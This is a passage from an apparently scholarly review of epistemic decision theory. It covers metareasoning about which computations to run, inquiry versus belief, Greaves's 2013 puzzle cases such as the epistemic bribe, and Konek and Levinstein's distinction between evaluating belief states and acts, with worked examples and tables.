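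People sometimes use physical movements in place of mental computation. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio studied players of Tetris, a video game about fitting falling shapes together. Players rotated the shapes more often than was needed to place them. They began rotating in earnest within 400 to 600 milliseconds of a shape appearing, and occasionally before the whole shape was visible, so they could not have been following a finished plan. Kirsh and Maglio argue that rotating a shape on the screen, rather than mentally, makes it quicker and easier to recognize the shape or see where it fits. They call such moves "epistemic actions". These are physical moves rather than adoptions of beliefs, and each takes a little time but gives the player a result that is hard to work out mentally.

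### What a causal evaluator sees

In all these models the agent chooses a computation and the world, or the mathematics, supplies the result. Choosing to run a check therefore adds a second influence on the conclusion without removing the first:

truth → conclusion ← decision to check

Intervening on the decision to check leaves the arrow from truth to conclusion intact, so an agent that evaluates the check causally can expect its conclusion to tend to be right. But if the agent evaluates the *conclusion* causally, it cuts that arrow, as in the bridge example, and can compare only the effects of reaching each conclusion.

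In an example invented for this report, an agent has credence 0.6 in p and measures inaccuracy with the quadratic score. For a penalty of 0.02, it can run a check that is right nine times in ten, whether or not p is true. Alternatively, it can set its credence to 0.9 without making any inference.

The check supports p with probability 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58, and conditioning then raises the credence to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. Otherwise the credence falls to 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14. The expected loss is 0.089, or 0.109 with the penalty for checking. Staying at 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24, and writing in 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. So far a causal evaluator behaves well. It chooses the check, and because the score is proper, it has no incentive to write in a different credence.

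Now suppose that holding a credence of at least 0.9 brings a benefit b whether or not p is true, as it might if a client pays for a confident opinion. The agent would be certain to receive b by writing in 0.9, but would have only a 0.58 probability of receiving it by checking.

| Option | Expected loss, with costs | Chance of the benefit | Net loss if b = 0.4 | Net loss if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
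| Stay at 0.6 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Check and condition | 0.109 | 0.58 | **−0.123** | −0.239 |
| Write in 0.9 | 0.330 | 1 | −0.070 | **−0.270** |

Writing in is the better choice when 0.33 − b is less than 0.109 − 0.58b, that is, when b exceeds about 0.53. Above about 0.57, an agent that did run the check would overwrite an unfavourable result, so whatever the check showed, it would end up at 0.9 or a little above. The agent would have no reason to run the check, because doing so would improve its expected accuracy by less than 0.001, far less than the 0.02 penalty for running it.

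The agent's arithmetic is correct. The credence it writes in cannot change whether p is true, and it has used its credence of 0.6 to work out that 0.9 will probably be inaccurate. It accepts that inaccuracy in exchange for b. Afterwards the agent will find the inaccuracy hard to detect, because with a credence of 0.9 it calculates an expected loss of 0.09 and regards every other credence as worse.

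EDT would do the same if the agent's choice were no evidence about p. The probability of p given that the agent writes in 0.9 would still be 0.6, so the threshold would still be 0.53. This is the natural assumption for an agent that knows it is writing in 0.9 for the money. If agents who write in 0.9 were right nine times in ten, perhaps because of an unnoticed hunch, the expected loss from writing it in would be only 0.09. A follower of EDT would then write in 0.9 even if b were zero. If such agents were right three times in ten, the expected loss would be 0.57, and b would have to exceed about 1.10. Evidential evaluation therefore restores a connection between conclusion and truth only where the agent's choices already carry information about the truth, and it can make matters worse. Pruss (2025), in *Epistemic utilities and decision theories*, suspects that the two theories disagree far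 more often than the literature on strange cases like Newcomb's suggests, because people gain information nearly every time they act, but warns that something may be wrong with the argument.

The problem arises only if an agent can set a credence directly and is rewarded for having it. Some proposals remove the reward by keeping the agent's goals from influencing how it forms beliefs. Metareasoning models instead remove the option: the agent may run any computation but must accept the result. This seems to be the more modest restriction, though it has its own difficulties.

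### Deciding what to decide

To choose well among computations, an agent has to estimate their value. Estimating is also a computation and uses resources, so it seems the agent should first ask whether the estimate is worth making, and before that whether this question is worth asking, and so on. The theory of Hay and colleagues does not by itself escape this regress, because it subtracts an amount c from the agent's utility for each simulation but nothing for working out the best strategy.

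One reply is to accept a rough answer at the second level. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, but that some metareasoning can do better than either none or a perfect analysis that takes too much computation. A common compromise is the myopic rule, under which the agent assumes that it can run at most one more computation. This rule can make the agent stop too early. In the version of the bridge example where a collapse is worth −10, one inspection is worthless because the engineer would stay put after either result, so a myopic engineer never starts inspecting. But two inspections with independent errors are worth 0.355 before costs, since two good results would make her 99% confident and she would cross. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule favours computing, so does the best strategy,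 which means the rule errs only by stopping too early.

An agent or its designer can also work out a strategy once and use it many times. Hay and colleagues consider a choice between an option of known value and one with an unknown success rate, where every rate is equally likely at the start. They show that if each simulation lowers the agent's utility by c, the best strategy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations. When c is 0.01, the limit is 22 simulations, which can produce only 276 different tallies of successes and failures. A table could list what to do for each tally, and looking up an entry takes very little computation.

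Skyrms also points out that a policy can be bad even if every step in it looks sensible. Suppose free information is always available and the agent can always postpone its decision. An agent that takes one more look every time never acts. Good's theorem doesn't justify this policy, though it seems to, because it compares choosing now with choosing later, and this agent never chooses. Skyrms also discusses a "mean demon" who has put $1,000 in box A if she predicted that the agent would take box B, and $1,100 in box B if she predicted A. As the agent leans towards B, it becomes more confident that the money is in A, and vice versa. Reed Richter took such cases to count against CDT. Skyrms replies that the agent should have compared deciding at once with a course of deliberation that might end in no decision. A time limit would be one solution.

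These replies show that an agent can reason well despite the regress. They stop the regress by relying on a procedure that the agent does not evaluate on that occasion, such as a myopic rule, a table or a deadline. Without such a procedure, the agent would have to choose every part of its own reasoning and could never start.

### Predicting a result before computing it

When the engineer recalculates the load from drawings she already has, the answer follows from what she knows. In ordinary probability theory, anything that follows logically from a certainty is also certain. An agent with coherent credences would therefore already have the answer, and Good's theorem would give the calculation a value of zero. To find the calculation worthwhile, the engineer must be uncertain about something that her information settles, as Skyrms points out.

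But she only needs to know how likely each result is and how far she could trust it, not which result she will get. Hay and colleagues build this into their definitions by treating each computation as a random variable statistically related to the values of the options. For example, a Go program can estimate fairly well how often one more simulated game changes the choice of move, even though it can't compute the result of that game without running it.

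Skyrms gives a more general answer, which also covers what Good called "dynamic probability", where credences change through thinking alone. Skyrms's condition M is that, for every proposition q and every possible later credence x,

P(q | my later credence in q will be x) = x.

If an agent that satisfies the condition learned now what it will later think, it would adopt that opinion, so its present credence is the average of its possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities. Skyrms shows that this is enough for Good's theorem, whatever causes the change of mind. The value of the best available act, plotted against credence, never curves downwards, so spreading the credence out around the same average cannot lower the expected value. In the first bridge example, the best act is worth nothing at a credence of 0.1 or 0.5, but it is worth 0.5 at a credence of 0.9. An equal chance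 of ending at 0.1 or 0.9 is therefore worth 0.25, while staying at 0.5 is worth nothing. The argument applies whether the engineer's credence changes through arithmetic or through looking at the bridge.

Condition M also distinguishes inferring a credence from writing one in. The agent in the table expects that if it checks and gets a favourable result, p will be true with the probability it then assigns. If it instead plans to write in 0.9, it still thinks p has probability 0.6 given that its later credence will be 0.9, so it does not regard the change as learning. Skyrms compares this to the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would make him stop believing the rocks were dangerous, and took precautions because he did not trust the opinion he was about to have.

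An agent that violates the condition can also guarantee itself a loss through bets it considers fair at the time. Before writing in 0.9, the agent would sell for $0.60 a ticket that pays $1 if p is true. Afterwards it would buy the same ticket back for $0.90, losing $0.30 whether or not p is true. This shows that the agent can't describe what it is doing as inquiry, though it may accept the loss if its benefit b is worth more than $0.30.

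An agent may satisfy the condition and still be quite wrong about how reliable their calculations are, so satisfying it doesn't show that their trust is deserved. The condition also cannot rule out self-fulfilling confidence, like that of James's climber.

### Inquiry with an ulterior motive

An agent that may choose only its inquiries still has some influence over what it ends up believing. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, describes a nervous parent who cannot sleep and telephones to confirm that a child has arrived safely. The parent wants a particular belief and seeks evidence for it, without any self-deception. Kelly generalizes this into a policy of investigating topics where the current evidence is unwelcome, in the hope that it will change, and leaving alone those where it is welcome. The beliefs of someone who followed this policy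 would fit their evidence at every moment, but over time would lean towards those that are useful or pleasant to have.

Such a policy can achieve only so much for any one proposition. If the agent conditions and understands its own experiment, its possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, must average to its present one. Starting from 0.6, it can therefore have at most a 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, chance of reaching 0.9. The check in the example gives it a chance of 0.58. It could reach the limit with a test that always comes out positive if p is true and does so one time in six if p is false. A positive result would then take its credence to exactly 0.9, and a negative one to 0. The limit still applies if the agent tests repeatedly and stops as soon as its credence reaches 0.9. The agent can choose an experiment that makes a welcome conclusion more likely, but its credence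 will then fall further, on average, when the conclusion does not come.

The limit can fail if an agent's evidence does not reveal what evidence the agent has. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, calls the view that this can happen externalism, and takes from Bernhard Salow the warning that externalists who condition can design experiments certain to raise their credence in whatever they like. The following dial example has the structure of a four-possibility case in Gallow's paper. The dial's hand is equally likely to point to any of four positions in a row, numbered 1 to 4. If it points to 1 or 2, the observer learns from a quick glance only that it is not at 4, and if it points to 3 or 4, only that it is not at 1. Before looking, the observer has credence 1/2 that the hand is at 2 or 3. Conditioning on either "not at 4" or "not at 1" raises this to 2/3. The observer therefore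 knows beforehand that the glance will raise the credence, and the expected quadratic loss rises from 0.25 to 0.278.

Opponents of externalism reply that a rational observer also notices how their own credences have changed. The observer can then tell which glance they have had, and so learns either that the hand is at 1 or 2 or that it is at 3 or 4. Either way, their credence returns to 1/2. Gallow grants that people sometimes lack such self-knowledge, and concludes that they should not update by conditioning in those cases. Gallow instead proposes the updating rule with the highest expected accuracy among those that such a person could follow. This rule agrees with conditioning whenever the person can tell what evidence they have. Both replies block deliberate self-delusion, but the first relies on self-knowledge that Schoenfield doubted people always have.

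People who steer their inquiries without realizing it are in a different position. In *Epistemic Feedback Loops*, Hughes describes Levi, who fears that his football teammates dislike him, so he unconsciously seeks out signs that they like him and avoids signs that they don't. Levi responds sensibly to the evidence he has collected, but Hughes considers the resulting belief irrational, or at least defective, because his way of collecting evidence could easily have misled him. Levi's ignorance is essential to the case, because according to Hughes the friendly signs would not count as evidence for someone who knew how he had come by them. The nervous parent's call, by contrast, could have brought bad news, which the parent would have believed, and this difference seems more important than the motive.

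An agent can also get a belief it wants by changing the world. Kelly borrows from Richard Feldman the case of someone who will receive a large sum for believing that the lights are on in their office, and who switches them on. *Interventions in inquiry* (Carr 2025) shows that this strategy also works when accuracy is the only goal. A biologist who wants accurate beliefs about a small, unpredictable ecosystem could observe it for years and remain uncertain about much of it, or burn it to ash and easily predict its future. Someone who wants to know the chance of drawing a blue ball from an urn could watch a series of draws, or pour in blue dye and be sure that the chance is 1. If good inquiry were whatever maximizes the expected accuracy of one's later beliefs, it would require burning the ecosystem and dyeing the balls.

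Carr argues that people can acquire true beliefs by discovering truths or by creating them, and that only discovery has value for inquiry. Carr therefore explores a principle on which accuracy about a proposition counts only if none of the agent's options would change its chance of being true. Experiments can still have value under this principle, even though they interfere with things. A biologist who introduces a new species into an ecosystem can learn what happens when one does so, and the biologist has no control over that fact. But the principle also has the odd consequence that if the biologist asks how many species there will be next year, and can influence the number, getting it right has no value in itself. Carr neither endorses nor rejects the principle.

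### Reasons to inquire and reasons to believe

Why may an agent choose its inquiries for almost any purpose, but not its conclusions? In 2003, Thomas Kelly published an objection to the view that there is no deep difference between the two. On that view, believing what the evidence supports is itself a means to having true beliefs. But a given person has no goal of believing the truth about many propositions, such as whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed. If evidence were a reason for belief only because of such goals, people who did not care whether Russell was right-handed could ignore overwhelming evidence about it without making any mistake. Yet people treat evidence as a reason for anyone, whatever that person wants.

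A defender of the view can answer that everyone, or nearly everyone, wants to believe truths in general, just as everyone wants to be happy. Examples like Russell's handedness make this hard to accept, because people seem content to have no opinion about such matters. A lack of interest is a good reason not to inquire, but it does not excuse a bad belief. Nobody is obliged to count the blades of grass in a lawn, the usual example of a truth not worth knowing, but as Carr observes, it is still irrational to hold contradictory beliefs about the number.

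Norms on inquiry therefore concern acts, which may reasonably depend on curiosity, money or the time available, while norms on belief concern the fit between an opinion and the evidence, however the person came to consider the question. Kelly's earlier paper distinguishes assessing a belief from assessing the acts that lead to it, and allows that it can be rational to cause oneself to hold an irrational belief. In the invented example, the causal calculation may be right about the *act* of writing in 0.9 when b is large, but it gives no support to the credence of 0.9. Richard Foley, whom Kelly criticizes, thinks that practical considerations can sometimes make the belief itself rational, all things considered, but he and Kelly could still agree that b is not evidence for p.

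Philosophers disagree about whether inquiry has norms of its own. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to David Thorstad's work presents his position as a rival to the view that epistemic norms govern inquiry as they govern belief. Thorstad treats inquiry as a kind of practical decision-making in which the inquirer's limited time, memory and effort are central. This fits Russell and Wefald's models well, since their agents value computations for the decisions that result. Carr thinks inquiry has a distinctive value, and points to research on animals, where what is best for the inquiry can conflict with what is morally right.

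For the agent tempted to write in 0.9, this disagreement matters less than the distinction between inquiry and belief, which is easiest to draw when the benefit is something like money. An agent that cares only about accuracy wouldn't be tempted by the client's fee. It could still be tempted to adopt an unsupported belief if doing so made many of its other beliefs more accurate, as in some of the cases Greaves published in 2013.

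## Greaves's puzzle cases of 2013: beliefs that change what they are about

In "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013), Hilary Greaves asked how an agent should choose its credences when the truth depends on which ones it chooses. Her earlier proof with Wallace excluded such cases by using the same probabilities for every option. That approach suits a pure observer, whose opinions neither influence their subject matter nor provide evidence about it. An astronomer estimating the mass of a star is in practice a pure observer, but someone predicting their own success at work may not be.

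There was also a philosophical reason to drop the restriction. Accuracy-first epistemology tries to justify the rules of rational belief as good means to accurate credences. For a pure observer with a proper score, pursuing accuracy and respecting the evidence lead to the same credences, so we cannot tell which of the two makes a belief rational. They can lead to different credences only if adopting a belief bears on what is true.

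Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, compare this step with the history of practical decision theory. Savage's 1954 theory applied only where the agent's acts made no difference to the probabilities of the states. Attempts to drop that condition produced evidential decision theory (EDT) and then causal decision theory (CDT). Greaves constructed an epistemic counterpart of each and tested them on five cases.

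### Promotion and Leap

In Promotion, Alice hopes to be promoted by an insecure boss who favours people lacking confidence. She is bad at acting, so she shows exactly as much confidence as she has. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, the chance that she gets it is 1 − x. Roth (2026), in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, describes a similar, more everyday case in which a speaker finishes on time only when they don't believe they will.

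The Leap case adds exact numbers to James's example of the climber. If Bob tries to jump a chasm with credence x that he will succeed, his chance of success is x.

Suppose Alice treats her problem like the die example. She takes the states to be "promoted" and "not promoted", and her present credence in a promotion is 0.2. Under a proper score, she then expects 0.2 to score best, and she would expect the same of any other credence she started with. But this calculation ignores the effect of her credence on her boss's decision. If she holds 0.2, her chance of promotion is 0.8.

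The mistake is in her choice of states. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, uses a baseball example to show how much this choice matters. Harry has credence 0.9 that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox and must take one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. If the states are "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win", the bets have expected values of $0.70 and −$0.70. But if the states are "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet pays a dollar more in each state, so it has the higher expected value whatever the probabilities. The second calculation is absurd because Harry's choice of bet affects how likely he is to win it.

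EDT deals with this by letting the probabilities vary with the option. Let a be the act of adopting a certain credence function, and let each s settle every proposition the agent has credences about. Evidential epistemic decision theory recommends the act with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s),

where u(a, s) is the epistemic utility of the credences that a produces if s is true.

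CDT keeps fixed probabilities but restricts what they can be probabilities of. Each K must be a hypothesis about how the truth depends causally on the agent's credences. Causal epistemic decision theory recommends the act with the highest value of

U(a) = Σ P(K) × [ Σ P(s | a and K) × u(a, s) ].

The bracketed term is the act's expected epistemic utility if K is true, so K can be a hypothesis that specifies only how likely each outcome would be.

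One could imagine, for instance, that Alice's boss has a secret limit, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and promotes her if her confidence is below it. Her credence does not affect the limit, so each possible limit keeps its weight. But it does affect whether she is promoted, since a fraction 1 − x of the possible limits lie above x. The evidential formula gives the same probability, because a credence of x is also evidence that her chance is 1 − x. Under both theories, her expected loss is

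(1 − x)(1 − x)² + x × x² = 1/4 + 3(x − 1/2)².

The loss is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 0.25. At her original 0.2 it would be 0.52. One half is also the only credence that matches the chance it creates, so here the theories agree with what most people would say.

Leap is harder to judge. Bob's expected loss is

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x),

which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and reaches its highest value, 0.25, at x = 1/2. Both theories therefore permit only certainty of success or certainty of failure. Yet every credence Bob could adopt matches his chance exactly. If he holds 0.6, his chance is 0.6, and someone who knew this and had no influence on the jump would hold 0.6 too. Greaves felt pulled both ways.

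The two permitted options are equally good epistemically. James had noticed this about the climber: "doubt, and you shall again be right, for you shall perish". Bob has an excellent practical reason to prefer believing in success, because the belief would help him survive, but accuracy alone gives him no reason to prefer either option.

### Embezzlement and Arrogance

A credence can also be evidence about the truth without influencing it. Embezzlement is Greaves's epistemic version of Newcomb's problem. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled funds. The colleague, a very reliable predictor, had access to some informative files and predicted how confident Charlie would be of his guilt. If he predicted credence x, there is a chance of x that he scrambled the files, replacing each statement with its negation if a fair coin landed heads. Charlie has now read the files,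 which assert n propositions. Each proposition has probability 1/2 if the files were scrambled and is certainly true otherwise. What should Charlie believe about the colleague's guilt and about the n propositions?

To keep the numbers simple, suppose the colleague never predicts wrongly. If Charlie adopts credence x in his guilt, the probability of scrambling is x, and each proposition in the files has probability 1 − x/2. The best credence in each proposition is then also 1 − x/2, with an expected loss of (x/2)(1 − x/2). The evidential theory therefore assigns credence x a total expected loss of

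(1 − x)² + n(x/2)(1 − x/2).

If Charlie is certain of guilt, the loss is n/4, because Charlie can only have credence 1/2 in each of the n propositions in the files. Certainty of innocence gives a loss of 1, but the files are then trustworthy and add no further loss. With ten propositions the losses are 2.5 and 1, so the evidential theory recommends being certain that the colleague is innocent, despite conclusive evidence of guilt.

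The causal theory avoids this. The colleague either scrambled the files or left them alone before Charlie chose what to believe, so Charlie's present credence that the colleague scrambled them, r, stays the same whichever option Charlie considers. The credence in guilt, x, then affects only the first term, (1 − x)², and the best choice is x = 1.

A defender of the evidential theory could object that its followers end up with more accurate beliefs, as one-boxers end up with more money. Arntzenius answers the practical version of this objection with a case in which evidential theorists do worse. Mary follows EDT and can take either of Harry's two bets on each of a long series of games. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor announces whether she will win her next bet. She prefers the Red Sox bet whichever announcement she hears, because it loses only $1 if she is going to lose and wins $2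 if she is going to win. So she always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while a follower of CDT who always bets on the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents. Such results therefore do not consistently favour one theory.

The causal theory gives Charlie a good credence about the colleague's guilt but the wrong credences about the files. If r is 0.2, it recommends a credence of 0.9 in each proposition. This doesn't account for the fact that Charlie will be certain of the colleague's guilt, which is excellent evidence that the colleague predicted this certainty and scrambled the files. The credence in each proposition should therefore be 1/2.

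Arrogance involves only one proposition, and the causal theory gets this case wrong. Dave wonders whether he is arrogant. He thinks that arrogant people tend not to believe they are arrogant, so a low credence that he is arrogant would be evidence that he is, and a high credence would be evidence that he isn't. If he learned that he would end up with credence x, he would assign probability 1 − x to being arrogant. His credence does not cause him to be arrogant or modest.

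The evidential theory treats Dave like Alice and recommends 1/2. The causal theory treats his arrogance as a fact his choice cannot affect, so it belongs to the hypotheses K and keeps its present probability, whatever that is, and the best credence is equal to that probability. Alice made the same mistake with "promoted" and "not promoted", but here the causal theory endorses it. If Dave's present probability is 0.2 and he follows the advice, he settles on 0.2, but his own beliefs then imply that he is arrogant with probability 0.8.

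### Deliberating until nothing changes

Causal decision theory has the same trouble with actions. Arntzenius uses an example from Andy Egan, in which Johnny can press a button that will kill every psychopath. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but it is 0.9 conditional on his pressing and 0 conditional on his not pressing.

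If Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, pressing has an expected utility of 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, so CDT tells him to press. Once he is sure that he will press, that credence rises to 0.9 and pressing is worth 1 − 90 = −89. If he changes his mind, the credence falls to 0 and pressing is worth 10. Whatever he decides, he regrets it as soon as he takes his own decision into account. Arntzenius thinks that a rational person should never be able to foresee such regret.

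The remedy, which Arntzenius credits mainly to Skyrms's work on deliberation, is for Johnny to make up his mind gradually. When pressing looks better, he becomes somewhat more confident that he will press, without becoming certain. That raises his credence that he is a psychopath, so he calculates again, and he continues until there is nothing left to adjust. This happens when pressing is worth exactly 0, which requires a credence of 1/11 that he is a psychopath and of 10/99 that he will press. (The published article gives slightly different figures, −80 for the value of pressing after he decides and 9/110 and 10/110 for the final credences, but these do not follow from the utilities it lists.)

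Such a resting point always exists if there are finitely many acts and states and if small changes in Johnny's credences produce only small changes in the next round. Arntzenius derives this from Brouwer's fixed point theorem. The gradual adjustment only helps find the resting point, since an ideally rational person would be there from the start. If there are several resting points, Arntzenius requires one with the highest expected utility.

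Strangely, Johnny finishes deliberating without having decided. He has a credence of about 0.1 that he will press, and the theory does not determine whether he should. Arntzenius admits he is uneasy about this. On this view, decision theory evaluates the agent's credences about its own actions rather than the actions themselves, which makes every decision a little like an epistemic one.

Greaves applied the same idea to the causal theory of belief. In the deliberational version, an agent may settle on a set of credences only if they still have the best causal expectation once the agent takes into account that it is settling on them. Dave begins with a credence of 0.2 that he is arrogant, notices that holding it would be evidence for 0.8, and moves up a little. If he moves a tenth of the way each time, he goes to 0.26, then to about 0.31, and approaches 1/2. At 1/2, learning that he will hold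 that credence leaves the probability that he is arrogant at 1/2, so he has no reason to move again.

Dave's deliberation also ends more neatly than Johnny's, because a proper score of the kind Greaves uses makes exactly one credence best for any given probability of arrogance. Dave can't be left hesitating between two credences, so the oddity that bothered Arntzenius doesn't arise in this case.

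Charlie benefits too. The evidence of guilt is conclusive whatever happened to the files, so Charlie keeps a credence of 1 in the colleague's guilt throughout. Taking this into account raises the probability that the colleague scrambled the files to 1, and the credence in each of the n propositions settles at 1/2.

Bob and Alice neither gain nor lose by deliberating in this way. The calculation already included the effect of Bob's credence on his jump, and learning which credence he will adopt does not change what the other options would have led to. He must still be certain of success or of failure. If the theory had required only that credences match the chances they create, it would have allowed him any credence.

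### Imps and the epistemic bribe

Emily is walking in the Garden of Epistemic Imps, where a child is playing on the grass in plain view. In a summerhouse nearby are n other children who can read her mind. Greaves uses C₀ for the proposition that there is a child in front of Emily. If Emily's credence in C₀ is x, each of the other children will come out to play with a chance of 1 − x/2. So if she is certain that C₀ is true, each has a 1/2 chance of coming out, and if she is certain that it is false, they will all come out. She has to choose her credence in C₀ and, for each of the other children, her credence that it will come out.

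Emily has overwhelming evidence for C₀. If she respects it, she holds credence 1 in C₀ and her loss there is 0. She can then do no better than credence 1/2 for each of the other children, which gives a loss of 1/4 each, or n/4 in total. If she could instead persuade herself that the child isn't there, her loss on C₀ would be 1, the maximum, but she could be certain, correctly, that all the other children will come out. Greaves objects that accuracy-first epistemology seems to recommend taking this epistemic bribe.

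The calculation resembles Charlie's, but this time Emily's belief really does influence what the children do. Whatever her credence x in C₀, the best credence in each of the others is 1 − x/2. The total expected loss is

(1 − x)² + n(x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + (n/4 − 1) × x(2 − x).

As x rises from 0 to 1, so does x(2 − x), so which credence has the lowest total loss depends on whether n/4 is more or less than 1. With fewer than four children in the summerhouse, Emily should respect her evidence. With exactly four, every credence in C₀ has a total loss of 1. With more than four, the lowest loss comes from denying that the child is there. For n = 10 the formula becomes 1 + 3x − 3x²/2, which Konek and Levinstein also derive.

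| Credence in C₀ | Credence in each other child | Loss on C₀ | Loss on the ten others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.475 | 1.285 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |

Under this score, a compromise is never the best option, except at n = 4, where the options tie. The further Emily moves from the evidence, the more accurate she is overall.

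How much accuracy Emily can gain by going against her evidence about C₀ depends on how one measures accuracy, as Konek and Levinstein point out, but for any measure there is a version of the case in which doing so gives the better expected score. This is true even of the logarithmic score, which penalizes certainty in a falsehood infinitely. Its loss is −ln c for a true proposition held with credence c, and −ln(1 − c) for a false one, so a credence of 0 in C₀ would give Emily an infinite loss. But a low credence above 0 can still beat respecting the evidence. With ten children, respecting the evidence has an expected loss of 10 × ln 2, or 6.93, while holding a credence of about 0.06 in C₀ and 0.97 in each of the others has an expected loss of about 4.16.

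Deliberation doesn't help Emily either. If she expects to adopt credence 0 in C₀, she also expects all ten children to come out, and denying C₀ still looks better than any alternative. If she expects to respect her evidence, she gives each child a 1/2 chance of coming out and sees that she could do better by denying C₀. Her deliberation therefore settles on taking the bribe. Dave's first choice was unstable because it was bad news about his arrogance, whereas the news that Emily will take the bribe is good.

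She will not regret it afterwards, either. She will then be certain that there is no child in front of her, and her expected loss, calculated with her new credences, will be zero. An observer could point to the child, but her own calculation would give her no reason to reconsider.

It is less clear what state of mind the bribe would leave her in. Schwarz, in the blog post *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, points out that Emily could hardly deny C₀ and change nothing else. If she still thinks that she seems to see a child and that her eyes are working, her beliefs don't fit together. She would have to deny having the experience, or believe, for example, that a drug is making her hallucinate. These further false beliefs would also reduce her accuracy. If she had to be certain of two of them, she would lose 3 points of accuracy instead of 1, and it would take thirteen children rather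 than ten to make the bribe worthwhile.

Schwarz compares Emily's case with one from David Christensen, in which someone meets a fish expert at a party and has a device that finds a proposition about fish on which the two disagree, then replaces the person's belief with the expert's. Christensen thought that using the device would be reasonable, and Schwarz is inclined to agree, even if the exchange adds a false belief to many equally important true ones. Schwarz therefore doubts that the trouble with Emily's bribe is that her beliefs influence the other children. Schwarz suggests a more likely explanation is that beliefs about whether our senses are reliable matter far more than beliefs about fish or about who will come out to play.

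Giving C₀ more weight would make the bribe require more children without ruling it out. If C₀ counted a hundred times as much as each of the other propositions, Emily would need more than 400 children instead of more than four. Only an infinite weight would rule out the bribe for any number of children, and she would then have to give up any amount of other knowledge to avoid the slightest inaccuracy about C₀.

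### The verdicts compared

In the table, n is 10 for Embezzlement and Imps, and Charlie's colleague is assumed to predict perfectly. The last column gives what the agent's evidence seems to support.

| Case | Evidential | Causal | Deliberational causal | Intuitive verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Unclear |
| Embezzlement | 0 in guilt, 1 in each statement | 1 in guilt, 1 − r/2 in each statement | 1 in guilt, 1/2 in each statement | 1 in guilt, 1/2 in each statement |
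| Arrogance | 1/2 | Whatever Dave starts with | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Imps | 0 in C₀, 1 in each other child | 0 in C₀, 1 in each other child | 0 in C₀, 1 in each other child | 1 in C₀, 1/2 in each other child |

Greaves concluded cautiously that the deliberational version of the causal theory handles most of the cases well, but that no epistemic decision theory seemed able to match people's judgements about cases like Imps. She took this as support for the view that the pursuit of accuracy and the ordinary notion of epistemic rationality are fundamentally different. Berker (2013) argued more firmly for a related conclusion. Ethical theories that explain what people ought to do by how much good it produces often imply implausible trade-offs, and Berker held that theories that explain what people ought to believe in this way have the same fault.

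Roth gives a version of the bribe that does not require credences or scoring rules. Someone is putting mystery presents into numbered boxes. The first present is visibly a pile of mud in transparent wrapping. If you believe that the first box contains a good present, the giver will put the good presents in the even-numbered boxes, and you can have true beliefs about all the rest. Otherwise the giver will distribute them at random. Roth agrees that believing the mud is a good present would be useful, but also completely irrational.

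In Greaves's Arrogance case, only the simple causal theory fails. It varies Dave's credence while holding fixed the fact about which that credence is evidence, as if something outside him had set the credence. This treats his own conclusion as an intervention. Either conditioning on the choice or deliberating until the choice is stable corrects the error. In Embezzlement, the causal theory makes a milder version of the same error about how far Charlie should trust the files. The evidential theory makes a worse mistake there, since it implies that Charlie should deny the colleague's guilt in order to receive good news about the files.

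The theories all fail in Imps for the same reason. Emily's credence causes the other children to come out and is also evidence that they will, so conditioning and intervening give the same probabilities, and switching to EDT doesn't help. Removing money and comfort from the agent's goals doesn't help either, because the reward Emily gets for her credence is accuracy.

If Emily could choose only her inquiries, as agents in metareasoning models do, she could not take the bribe. She starts with a credence of 1 in C₀, and conditioning on what she found would never lower it.

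## Evaluating belief states instead of acts of believing: the replies to Greaves

In Greaves's theories, an agent compares credences by how accurate it would be after adopting them. Emily, for example, can make ten of her beliefs perfectly accurate by denying that there is a child in front of her. Konek and Levinstein accept this calculation but object that it evaluates something Emily might do, whereas epistemology should evaluate the beliefs she would then have.

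Suppose Emily takes the bribe and becomes certain that the first child is absent and that the other ten will come out. Her credences would fit the world better if the one about the first child were 1 and the rest stayed the same. But if she actually raised that credence to 1, each of the other children would have only a 1/2 chance of coming out, and she would end up less accurate. Both claims are true, but the first evaluates the state of being certain that all eleven children are out, and the second evaluates the act of getting into that state.

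### A formula for states and a formula for acts

Let c(w) be the agent's present credence that w is the actual world, where a world settles every question on which the agent has an opinion. Let I(q, w) be the inaccuracy of the credence function q in w. Konek and Levinstein evaluate q as a state by

Σ c(w) × I(q, w),

and the act of adopting q by

Σ c(w ‖ adopt q) × I(q, w).

In both cases a lower number is better. The double bar stands for "if the agent were to", so c(w ‖ adopt q) is the agent's credence that w would be the actual world if it were to adopt q. One way to calculate this credence is David Lewis's method of imaging, which moves the credence in each world where the agent does not adopt q to the most similar worlds where it does.

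The formula for acts is that of causal decision theory (CDT) for an agent that cares only about accuracy. The formula for states is the one Savage used in 1954, which leaves out any influence the option has on the world. It may look odd to use Savage's formula for the cases that led decision theorists to abandon it.

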